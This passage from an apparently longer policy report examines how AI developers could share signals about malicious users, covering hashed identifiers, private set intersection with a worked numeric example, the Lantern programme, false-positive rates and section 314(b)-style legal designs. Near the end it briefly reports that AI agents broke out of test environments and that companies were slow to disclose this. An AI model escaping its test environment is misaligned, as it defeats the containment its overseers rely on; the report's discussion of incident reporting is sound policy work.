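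Some account identifiers are also easier to replace than others. Anyone can create a new email address in a minute, but getting a new phone number or payment card takes more effort. The operators of the life-science platform that Anthropic banned were back within days, so a list of their old accounts would have helped other providers only briefly. Some identifiers also point to the wrong person, such as the owner of a stolen card.

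Behavioural patterns are useful against actors who hide other identifying details. A group may use new addresses at every provider but still work the same hours and send the same kinds of requests in the same order. However, a pattern never proves that two accounts belong to one person. It also reveals more about a user than an email address does, because it describes what they do and when.

Prompts can expose people who have never used the service, such as the victim whose letters a romance scammer pastes in, or the customers listed in a stolen database. Hashed prompts, which are on a think-tank list cited by Just Security, would reveal less, but their hashes match only if the prompts are identical. Hash matching is therefore much better suited to detecting distillation, where software may send the same questions to several companies, than to detecting scammers, who can reword a letter each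 time.

### Why hashing an email address doesn't hide it

Companies often hash email addresses before comparing them. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random, and the same text always produces the same string. Two providers could hash the addresses of their banned users, exchange the results and look for matches.

Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but anyone with a list of email addresses can guess the input by hashing each one and checking for a match. Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan estimate in *Four cents to deanonymize* that there were about five billion email addresses. At 2018 prices, hashing all of them with a common function would have taken one rented machine about ten milliseconds and cost less than a hundredth of a cent. Data breaches and marketing lists supply plenty of addresses to try. One marketing company charged four cents to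 recover an address from its hash and promised a 70% success rate.

The FTC staff's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) warns companies not to claim that hashed data is anonymous. It cites the FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses. According to the FTC, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing, and Facebook learned who was seeking counselling. A provider that sent a competitor the hashed email addresses of suspected criminals would likewise reveal who they were, at least if the competitor already had their addresses.

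A company can protect its own records by adding secret text to each address before hashing it. But two companies can compare the results only if they add the same text, which would protect the lists from outsiders who stole them but still let each company guess the other's addresses.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection avoids this problem by giving each company a secret that the other never learns. Catherine Meadows published the classic version in 1986. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PSI based on ECDH*, a draft internet standard, describe a modern form with these steps:

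1. Each company hashes its records into values it can do arithmetic with.
2. Each raises its own values to a secret power and sends the results to the other.
3. Each raises the values it has received to its own secret power and sends them back.
4. Each looks for results that appear on both lists.

An example with small numbers shows why this works. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means we divide each result by 23 and keep only the remainder. Provider A's secret power is 3 and Provider B's is 5. A has two suspects, whose email addresses hash to 4 and 9. B also has two, whose addresses hash to 4 and 7.

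| Value | Held by | After its owner's secret power | After the other provider's secret power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 4³ = 64, remainder 18 | 18⁵, remainder 3 |
| 4 | B | 4⁵ = 1,024, remainder 12 | 12³ = 1,728, remainder 3 |
| 9 | A | 9³ = 729, remainder 16 | 16⁵, remainder 6 |
| 7 | B | 7⁵ = 16,807, remainder 17 | 17³ = 4,913, remainder 14 |

The shared value ends as 3 in either order, because raising a number to the power 3 and then 5, or to 5 and then 3, gives the number to the power 15. The 9 ends as 6, which matches nothing on B's list. A now knows that its suspect with the value 4 is also on B's list. It also knows that B has another suspect, whose value ended as 14, but not that this value began as 7.

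With a number as small as 23, A could find B's secret by trying every power. Real systems use arithmetic on elliptic curves instead, with so many possible secrets that trying them all is impractical. A thief who stole only the masked list couldn't identify the people on it by hashing five billion email addresses, because the thief would also need the secret power.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. *On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes a related method that Google used for several years to measure how many people bought a product after seeing an advertisement. Each pair of companies typically ran about 1,000 comparisons a day, with around 100,000 records on each side, and one comparison of that size cost less than a tenth of a cent in the paper's tests. Comparing complete customer lists would be harder but possible. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single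 set of masked values for about a billion records could exceed 60 gigabytes.

### What matching can't do

The method finds only exact matches, as *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) points out, so it will miss an actor who uses different details at each provider. Ion and colleagues assume that the two companies already have the same kind of identifier for each person, but finding such an identifier is most of the difficulty in catching careful actors.

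The method also doesn't hide the matches themselves, a limitation that *DP-PSI* (2022) tries to address. If OpenAI and Anthropic compared all their customers, each would learn which of its customers also used its competitor. Almost all of those people would be innocent, and the information would be commercially valuable. The companies could expose far fewer people by comparing only suspects. They could also let only one side see the matches. For example, Anthropic could check its customers against OpenAI's banned users without OpenAI learning who Anthropic's customers were.

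A dishonest participant can still test guesses about who is on another company's list. If a company adds a journalist's address to its list and gets a match, it learns that the other company suspects that journalist. Showing only the number of matches doesn't prevent this. If a comparison with the journalist's address gives 51 matches and one without it gives 50, and nothing else has changed, the journalist must be on the other list. *AnonPSI* (2023) describes attacks of this kind, which use repeated comparisons with different lists. Limiting the number of comparisons slows these attacks. *PrivacyGo* (2025) proposes adding random dummy records so that the total no longer reveals whether one person is included, but this works only if both companies add them correctly.

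Cryptography also can't verify that a company's list is honest. Ion and colleagues' system assumes that both sides follow the rules, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages. Wang and colleagues consider participants who cheat, and acknowledge that a cheater can cause the other side to get the wrong result. AI providers would therefore need contracts and audits as well as cryptography. If a company has put an innocent person on its list of suspects, a correct match will help spread the mistake.

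### Lantern

Technology companies already share account details through Lantern, a programme against online child sexual exploitation run by the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance. A member that finds an offender can upload a "signal", such as an account name, a web link or the hash of an image, for other members to check against their own services. Approved members can view the signals on a platform that Meta developed. Lantern doesn't use private set intersection to keep unmatched signals secret.

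According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Lantern had 31 members at the end of that year, including three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals during the year:

- 574,702 web links
- 369,230 hashes
- 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI
- 6,941 pieces of account information.

Account information made up only 0.7% of the signals, but it can be very useful. In one case, Meta shared signals from an investigation into a man who was distributing images of child abuse. The payments company Block used them to find 18 Cash App accounts that it connected to suspected sales or purchases of such material. The Tech Coalition says that without Meta's information, it would have been difficult to recognise that these payments were related to child abuse. Microsoft found several linked Xbox accounts, and police told the companies that Meta's information had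 contributed to multiple arrests.

Lantern's members reported acting against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web links and 17,778 pieces of content in 2025. Tech Coalition's press release *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of over 350,000 actions, but that matches the total since 2023. The number of accounts fell from 102,082 in 2024, a figure given in Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Members report results voluntarily and have changed how they count them, so the fall doesn't prove that Lantern became less effective. But the coalition also acknowledges that members shared less account information than the year before, and that some signals concerned old activity that other companies had already dealt with. It now encourages members to share recent signals, and several for each offender, so that others have more chances to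 find a match.

Lantern has several safeguards that AI providers could copy. Companies must pass a review and sign a legal agreement before joining. A person must check each signal before a company uploads it, and the signal must relate to a breach of that company's rules against child exploitation. A company that receives a signal must investigate for itself and can act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. Lantern has no mechanism for automatic bans. Members have to delete signals on a schedule, and they removed 44,210 in 2025. When the suspected offender is a child, the coalition helps limit the signal to the company directly involved.

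The published figures don't show how well these safeguards work. The coalition counts the accounts that members acted against, but not how many of those decisions were wrong or how many users appealed successfully. Its 2025 report does say that 30 of the 31 members completed their annual training and review. (The other joined in late December.)

Lantern also has an easier task than AI providers would. A reviewer can often confirm that an image shows child abuse by looking at it, but can't confirm a romance scam from one love letter. Lantern has only begun to involve AI services. In 2025 members shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse, up from 327 in 2024, but all were web links from social media companies. The most common kind led to services that use AI to remove people's clothes in pictures. The coalition plans to form a group in 2026 for members that offer AI services.

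### False alarms among 100 million accounts

Each company needs to investigate flagged accounts because even a detector that sounds very accurate can flag more innocent accounts than malicious ones. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. This rate of one in 100,000 is a tenth of the rate in the earlier example of five weak signals. If the provider's detector catches 80% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent ones, it will flag 800 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones.

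The detector finds 800 of the 1,000 malicious accounts, but it also wrongly flags 0.01% of the 99,999,000 innocent accounts, or about 10,000. Only about 7% of the roughly 10,800 flagged accounts are malicious. If the provider banned them all, it would ban more than twelve innocent people for every malicious actor.

Now suppose the same people have accounts at a second provider. If the second provider copies the flags, it learns nothing new about who is malicious, and 10,000 innocent people may lose two accounts each. If it instead tests the flagged people with an independent detector that has the same error rates, it will confirm 640 of the 800 malicious accounts (80%) and flag about one of the 10,000 innocent ones (0.01%).

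| Rule | Malicious actors found | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider alone | 800 | About 10,000 | 7% |
| Second provider copies the flags | 800 | About 10,000, now at both providers | 7% |
| Both must flag the person independently | 640 | About 1 | Over 99% |
| Either may flag the person | 960 | About 20,000 | 5% |

Requiring both providers to agree misses 160 malicious actors that the first provider found. The first provider could still investigate these actors on its own, so agreement works better for deciding which cases to examine first than as a condition for every ban.

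Private set intersection would suit this arrangement. Each provider could make its own list of about 10,800 suspects and compare it with the other's. They would find roughly 641 people in common, and neither would learn who else was on the other's list. Each provider would finish its list before the comparison, so neither's suspicions could influence the other's.

Unfortunately, two detectors are never fully independent. Both may react to the same VPN, as in the earlier example of overlapping signals, or to an innocent security researcher who asks both companies' models about the same malware. The providers may even train their detectors on similar examples. If the second detector wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent people whom the first had flagged, 100 would remain instead of one, and 86% of the shared flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, 1,000 innocent people would remain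 and only 39% of the flags would be right. (Malicious actors who fooled neither detector might also overlap more than in the simple calculation, which would raise the 640 somewhat.)

Human reviewers can introduce the same problem. An investigator who knows that OpenAI has banned someone may read that person's ambiguous prompts less charitably. Providers could reduce this bias by having a reviewer reach a provisional decision before seeing the other company's opinion, although this would take longer and deprive the reviewer of useful context.

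### Bans without an appeal

Critics of sharing worry that companies will create a blacklist that people can't see or challenge. Before Lantern's launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned the *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) from BSR, a business consultancy. BSR warns that companies may penalise users without notice for what they did on another service, and that appeals may be ineffective or hard to use. It also expected some members to act on signals automatically, although most reviewed them by hand. If a signal is mistaken, several companies acting on it can do far more harm than one.

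In 2014, for example, the bank HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London and said only that the mosque fell outside its "risk appetite". It later emerged that World-Check, a database that many banks use to screen customers, had listed the mosque under terrorism. In 2017 the database's owner, Thomson Reuters, apologised and paid £10,000 in damages. HSBC didn't say whether the listing had influenced its decision, and a customer who doesn't know why a bank closed an account can't tell whose mistake to correct.

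A better precedent is ChexSystems, which American banks use to check whether applicants have had trouble with earlier accounts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see their file and dispute errors, and a bank that rejects someone because of the file has to tell them so. AI providers could tell a banned user that information from another company contributed to the decision, and let a new reviewer reconsider the case. If the company that shared the information had made a mistake, it could then correct the signal and notify everyone who received it.

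But notifying users also helps real criminals. A scammer who learns that a warning came from another provider knows to change the details they used there. The provider that received the warning may also lack the evidence to judge an appeal, because disclosure law can prevent the other provider from sharing the user's prompts. Providers would probably have to limit what they told users about the evidence, and some appeals would then fail because users couldn't respond to accusations they hadn't seen.

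The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, maintains a shared database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and texts so that its members can find copies. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) reports 408,000 distinct items in the database. Because a hash of a video identifies the video rather than a person, a mistaken entry does less direct harm than a mistaken account name. But a match doesn't show why somebody posted the video, which could be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another.

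Outsiders can't easily check such a database, because publishing the material would spread it. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a working group reviewed the criteria for including items and proposed ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT planned to implement recommendations during 2025. BSR suggests that Lantern's coalition look into independent audits and access for trusted researchers. Auditors could estimate how many entries are wrong without publishing any of them. But audits would give more people access to sensitive data, and an occasional audit would come too late for someone who had already lost an account.

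### Researchers and dissidents

Some innocent people behave much like the people providers are trying to catch. Safety researchers write jailbreaks to test models, and security professionals ask for help breaking into systems they have permission to test. If one provider mistook a safety researcher for a criminal and the others copied its decision, the researcher might not be able to test any leading model. Dissidents have good reasons to use VPNs and hide their names. BSR adds that companies are more likely to wrongly accuse members of some groups, including LGBTQ people and sex workers, of sexual exploitation.

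A hostile government could also exploit a sharing system by reporting its critics, much as the Chinese operation described earlier made false complaints to social networks. If such a complaint fooled one AI provider, that provider's warning could spread the accusation to the others. We don't know of any AI exchange where this has happened.

Providers can reduce these risks by sharing warnings only about clear breaches of narrow rules, after a manual review. They could also let researchers register before doing work that looks suspicious. But a register would help staff at universities and security companies more than independent researchers. The list itself would also be sensitive, and dissidents would have good reason not to put their names on it.

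Narrow rules are also harder to write for influence operations than for images of child abuse. Even in child protection, BSR found that companies lacked a standard definition of grooming, and it warned that the programme might gradually expand beyond its purpose. Companies would disagree much more about when a political campaign becomes a covert operation. They could require evidence of deception, such as fake identities, instead of judging the campaign's opinions. But activists under repressive governments also use false names, so someone would still have to judge why a person was using one.

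### Leaks and government demands

A shared list of suspects would attract thieves. In 2016 a security researcher found an old copy of World-Check, with about 2.2 million records, exposed on the internet. If a list shared by AI providers leaked, innocent people could be labeled as suspected criminals, and real criminals would learn which of their accounts to abandon.

Private set intersection reduces this risk because companies can compare records without building a central database. Where they need a database, BSR recommends preventing members from downloading signals in bulk and limiting how long the database keeps personal data. These measures make a leak less damaging but can't prevent an employee from copying individual records. Early deletion also makes mistakes harder to correct. After a member removes a signal from Lantern, the coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal.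 If another company banned someone because of that signal, the person couldn't use the coalition's records to show where the mistake began.

BSR warns that governments could also try to gain access to Lantern or influence how its members use it, and that this could lead to wrongful arrests. It recommends that members have a process for government requests that takes human rights into account, and that they publish annual figures. But BSR also thinks that publicity about the programme may lead governments to pressure companies for information about users.

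A good process can help a company reject unlawful requests and narrow overly broad ones, but the company may still have to obey a valid court order. Sharing makes this problem worse because a government can approach whichever recipient is easiest to compel. For example, an American provider might refuse to tell a foreign government about a dissident's account, while a competitor with staff in that country might feel unable to refuse. Providers could therefore send sensitive warnings only to companies with a specific reason to need them, as Lantern does in cases of suspected child abuse. However, they would then miss accounts at companies they hadn't thought to contact.

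## Which lessons of section 314(b) carry over to AI developers?

Section 314(b) removed much of the legal risk from sharing suspicions, yet many financial institutions never registered, and some registered institutions leave requests unanswered. AI developers might respond the same way if Congress gave them a similar safe harbor. How likely that is depends on how much they resemble banks.

| Feature | US financial institutions | AI developers |
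|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Thousands, of which about 7,200 have registered to share | Six in the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), though many more companies host or resell models |
| Duty to identify customers | Yes | No general duty, and an email address may be enough to open an account |
| Duty to report suspicions | Yes, in a suspicious activity report (SAR) | No general duty to report users, though companies must report child sexual abuse material they find |
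| Supervisor | FinCEN and the bank regulators | None for this purpose |
| Legal protection for sharing | Covers claims under any US law or contract, for suspected money laundering or terrorism | The 2015 Act covers hacking, and the 2026 bill would cover only antitrust claims |
| Kind of data | Payments, with an amount, a date and usually a named sender and recipient | Prompts, answers and account details, often without a reliable name |
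| Activity no firm can see | Cash, until someone deposits it | Open-weight models on private computers |

### What the two industries have in common

AI developers, like banks, each see only part of what some customers do. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a company that copies GPT-5.5 by sending some requests to OpenAI and others to Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI then can't see all the requests made to its own model. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the model developers.

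Routing services such as OpenRouter split requests up further. They let customers reach many companies' models through one API and may send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for it. The company running the model may see only the routing service's credentials, much as a bank may see a money transmitter's account but not the people whose money passes through it.

Sharing is also voluntary in both industries, and fear of lawsuits discourages it. In a 2024 analysis quoted in Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, legal teams at the leading AI companies would be unlikely to let ordinary employees cooperate with competitors. Banks had similar doubts about sharing information on fraud.

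The banks' experience is somewhat encouraging. After FinCEN relaxed its guidance in 2020, the number of registered institutions hardly changed, but existing users cited section 314(b) in far more SARs. The FMF's six members have already signed an agreement to share, so they are more like the banks that had registered than those that hadn't. If the guidance caused the increase, which isn't certain, clearer law might lead the FMF's members to share more too.

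### Where the comparison fails

The leading AI developers have a big advantage over banks because there are so few of them. Investigators at six companies can get to know one another, while a bank analyst may have to write to a stranger at one of thousands of institutions. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, which Felstead calls an example of how competitors can work together on safety. OpenAI's tip about the operation in Kenya shows that companies can share intelligence without a safe harbor written for AI.

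However, this advantage shrinks as more companies join. The FMF's members don't include xAI or any startups or small companies. CNAS argues that a forum without every major US developer would have gaps and be less credible. Cross-provider misuse can also involve image and video companies, cloud services and resellers, so an exchange that covered most of this misuse would need many members who didn't know one another.

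AI developers also lack the legal duties that give a bank a reason to ask other banks about a customer. When Bank A became suspicious of Ellis, who had deposited $9,000 at each of three banks, it had to consider whether to file a SAR, and the other banks' answers helped it decide. An AI provider that suspects a scammer can just ban the account, and learning what the scammer does elsewhere is extra work.

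SARs also give banks a common way to describe what they suspect. AI developers have no equivalent, so one company may record an incident as spam while another records it as an influence operation. A bank has checked its customer's name and date of birth, so it can usually tell whether another bank is asking about the same person. An AI provider may not be able to tell, even when both companies want to cooperate.

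AI developers also have no equivalent of FinCEN, which keeps the list of participants, explains the law and publishes some figures. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as lead agency. This would give companies access to federal threat intelligence and help with incidents, which is useful but isn't supervision. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which one took charge.

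Open-weight models hide activity, as cash does, but launderers usually want to get their cash into the banking system, and a bank can see it when they do. A scammer who writes a love letter with a private copy of Llama never has to show it to an AI provider. The scammer sends the letter to a victim, often through a social network or dating site. Those companies are like the bank that receives the cash, so an AI version of section 314(b) that admitted only AI developers would leave out some of the most useful participants.

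### Four designs

Policymakers could build on section 314(b) in at least four ways. They could give AI developers only a safe harbor, add a register of participants, create a central clearinghouse, or require companies to report misuse or answer one another's requests. For each design, the table shows which of the main causes of underuse among banks it would address.

| Cause of underuse | Safe harbor alone | Safe harbor with a register | Central clearinghouse | Duty to report or answer |
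|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the law | Yes, for the misuse it covers | Yes, and companies can check who else has protection | Only if a law also protects members | Yes, for whatever the law requires |
| Work of writing and answering requests | No | Slightly, by listing whom to contact | Yes, if software does the matching | No, it adds work |
| Unanswered requests | No | No | Partly, because software can find a match without a reply | A duty to answer would, a duty to report wouldn't |
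| No penalty for staying out | No | No | No | Yes |

Two of the published cases are a useful test because ChatGPT wrote prompts for another company's model in both. In No Bell, the operation that placed articles on African news sites, the user identified that model as Google's Gemini. In Stop News, OpenAI had the prompts for the videos but couldn't tell which company's model had produced the videos.

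### A safe harbor alone

This design has the most support in Congress. The antitrust bill before the U.S. Senate uses it, since it wouldn't require companies to register before sharing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for a similar exemption, modelled on the 2015 law on cyber threats, because dangerous flaws in AI models may also require companies to exchange information in real time. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute have instead asked the antitrust agencies for guidance, according to Just Security.

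AI developers disagree on whether they need an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a narrow one for work on safety, whereas OpenAI sees no need for it.

A safe harbor costs the government little, but it can harm innocent users. If it covered privacy claims, as section 314(b) does, someone whose details a company shared by mistake might have no remedy. Civil-liberties groups have opposed such laws before. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) fought bills on sharing cyber-threat information in 2012 and 2013 and called them "thinly veiled surveillance proposals", according to Common Dreams' *Stop Cyber Spying Campaign Tells Obama and Congress Drop Failed Cybersecurity Bills* (2015). We don't know of a comparable campaign against the 2026 bill. One reason may be that the bill doesn't change privacy law, which also makes it less useful.

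The bill would probably have made little difference to No Bell. The more likely obstacle there was the Stored Communications Act, which may have prevented OpenAI from sending Google the user's prompts. A broader safe harbor would have removed that obstacle. In Stop News, even the broadest safe harbor wouldn't have helped OpenAI work out whom to contact.

### A safe harbor with a register

Nobody seems to have proposed a direct copy of FinCEN's register for AI. CNAS comes closest, with a plan that combines legal guidance and an industry forum for developers, cloud companies and routing services. The forum would deal only with distillation. CNAS suggests building it on the FMF, but says the FMF would first have to admit more companies.

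CNAS particularly wants to include routing services because they hold the records that connect a request to a customer. It argues that they have reason to cooperate because their business depends on access to American models. But they also earn more by handling more requests, as CNAS acknowledges, so they might join and then contribute little. Banks have had this problem with institutions that register under section 314(b) but don't answer requests for information.

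The hardest question is whom to admit. Banks qualify for section 314(b) through their anti-money-laundering programmes, and AI companies have no equivalent. If any company could register, a grey-market reseller might join to learn which of its accounts other companies suspected. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends different levels of access and enforceable limits on use, so that sensitive information reaches only suitable participants. Someone would have to vet each applicant, and a small company might decide the paperwork wasn't worth it.

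A register would have added little in No Bell, because OpenAI and Google already belong to the FMF. It might have helped with Stop News by giving OpenAI a list of video companies it could safely warn. But OpenAI would probably have had to contact all of them, and the right one might not have registered.

### A central clearinghouse

With a clearinghouse, a company wouldn't need to know whom to ask, because each company could submit what it knew and software could look for matches. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashed signals for distillation, modelled on the one for terrorist content. If several companies submitted matching hashes, they would know they were probably seeing the same campaign, without showing one another the prompts.

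This could have worked unusually well in both test cases. Rewording usually defeats hash matching, but here ChatGPT had written the prompts, and the operators may well have pasted them into the other model unchanged. If so, OpenAI could have submitted hashes of the prompts, and Google or the unknown video company could have found the same text in its records, provided it had taken part and kept those records.

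The benefit would still have been modest in No Bell, because ChatGPT contributed much more to its reach than Gemini did. Finding the video company could have helped more in Stop News, because videos were central to that operation.

It isn't clear that the law would allow this. CNAS describes hashed prompts as "noncontent" signals and wants the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that existing exceptions to the Stored Communications Act permit sharing them. But its argument concerns distillation, and the exception for protecting a provider's own property would be harder to apply to propaganda.

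Proposals for a clearinghouse differ in what it would handle and who would run it. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls on the Department of Homeland Security to set up a center through which developers and government agencies would warn each other about attacks. Agencies would supply profiles of threat actors, and companies would supply early signs of coordinated campaigns. *AI Integrity* criticizes the center in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for serving industries that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. CNAS thinks there should be both a government center and an industry forum, because companies need to exchange large volumes of signals about distillation in real time. It also wants the National Security Agency to help companies identify the groups behind anonymous accounts.

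Others would rather use the information-sharing centers that several industries already run. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for this, and the FMF's director made a similar argument to a House Homeland Security subcommittee. This is sensible for hacking, where such channels are well established. But War on the Rocks points out that government and industry have no ready-made channel for biological threats, and the same seems to be true of scams that use several AI models.

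Several proposed exchanges wouldn't have helped in either test case because they concern AI systems that fail or become dangerous, not people who misuse them. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for reporting AI failures, accidents and security breaches. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* would require developers to give a sharing center documents about how they develop and deploy their models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that SAFE, the exchange proposed by the Open Secure AI Alliance, would set deadlines for companies to share incident information, such as 72 hours to notify customers. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* says the aim is to learn from incidents without assigning blame. That could encourage companies to admit mistakes, but it wouldn't identify a propagandist's other accounts.

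The main drawback of a clearinghouse is the damage it could do if it failed. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a breach or misuse of it could increase risk instead of reducing it, and recommends defining in advance what companies may not share. A mistaken entry would also reach every member at once.

### A duty to report or to answer

Unlike the first three designs, a legal duty would make a reluctant company take part. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers need a central reporting system to warn one another about users who switch models or use several. It considers both bank secrecy law and the rules on child sexual abuse material as templates, mainly for catastrophic misuse such as bioterrorism.

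The child-protection law requires companies to report the material they find but doesn't require them to search for it. Courts have upheld it partly for this reason, since the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, including those it makes private companies carry out. But a company can reduce its reporting duties by searching less. De Mello Barreto warns that AI companies might do this, for example by moving towards encrypted systems or models that run on users' own devices.

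Congress could instead require AI companies to keep certain records, as it has required of banks since 1970. The Supreme Court upheld the banking rules in 1974, in part because they targeted particular kinds of transactions and didn't give the government direct access without legal process. De Mello Barreto thinks AI chats may deserve stronger protection because they can reveal people's intimate thoughts and relationships. He suggests limits such as scanning only for specified dangers, deleting records after a set period and letting users sue over improper access.

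The Frontier Model Forum objected in May 2026 to linking sharing with reporting, warning that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to regulators. For example, OpenAI might choose not to ask Google about a suspicious user if Google's answer could oblige OpenAI to notify the government.

Information from another bank can already oblige a bank to file a SAR, yet banks' use of section 314(b) has grown. Some banks may still share less because of this obligation, so the growth doesn't refute the FMF's warning. However, a SAR is about a customer, and the law protects the bank that files it. Many proposed AI reports would be about the developer's own system, so a company could be reporting evidence of its own failure. The FMF's warning is much more convincing for reports of that kind, though the FMF represents the companies that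 would have to file them.

Voluntary disclosure can be slow. In 2026 AI companies often took weeks or months to reveal that their agents had broken out of test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In November Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for reporting such incidents. A White House group had already described reporting as a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the story from Axios, says that nobody had specified how the government would enforce it. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would legally require certain developers to report incidents to a federal department. Small companies would find any such duty hardest to meet, a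 point RAND makes about strict security requirements for AI developers in general.

A duty to report would have helped in No Bell and Stop News only if it covered influence operations and the government passed the warnings on. Most of these proposals concern catastrophic risks or failures of AI systems, so they probably wouldn't have applied. A broader duty would give the government far more information about what people write to chatbots, including their political views.

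A duty to answer other companies' requests would be narrower. It would directly address the unanswered requests that frustrate banks, and companies wouldn't have to send the government anything. In No Bell, Google would have had to check whether it had a matching account. In Stop News, OpenAI could have sent the video prompts to every company the duty covered, if the law let it share them. We don't know of anyone who has proposed this for AI developers, and it would need strict rules. Otherwise, a company could send requests to learn about a competitor's customers, and large companies could overwhelm small ones with requests.

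The deadline for responding would matter too. Banks have two weeks to answer law enforcement under section 314(a). That might have been quick enough for No Bell, but it would be too slow for some distillation campaigns. CNAS reports that MiniMax, a Chinese company that was allegedly distilling Claude, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.
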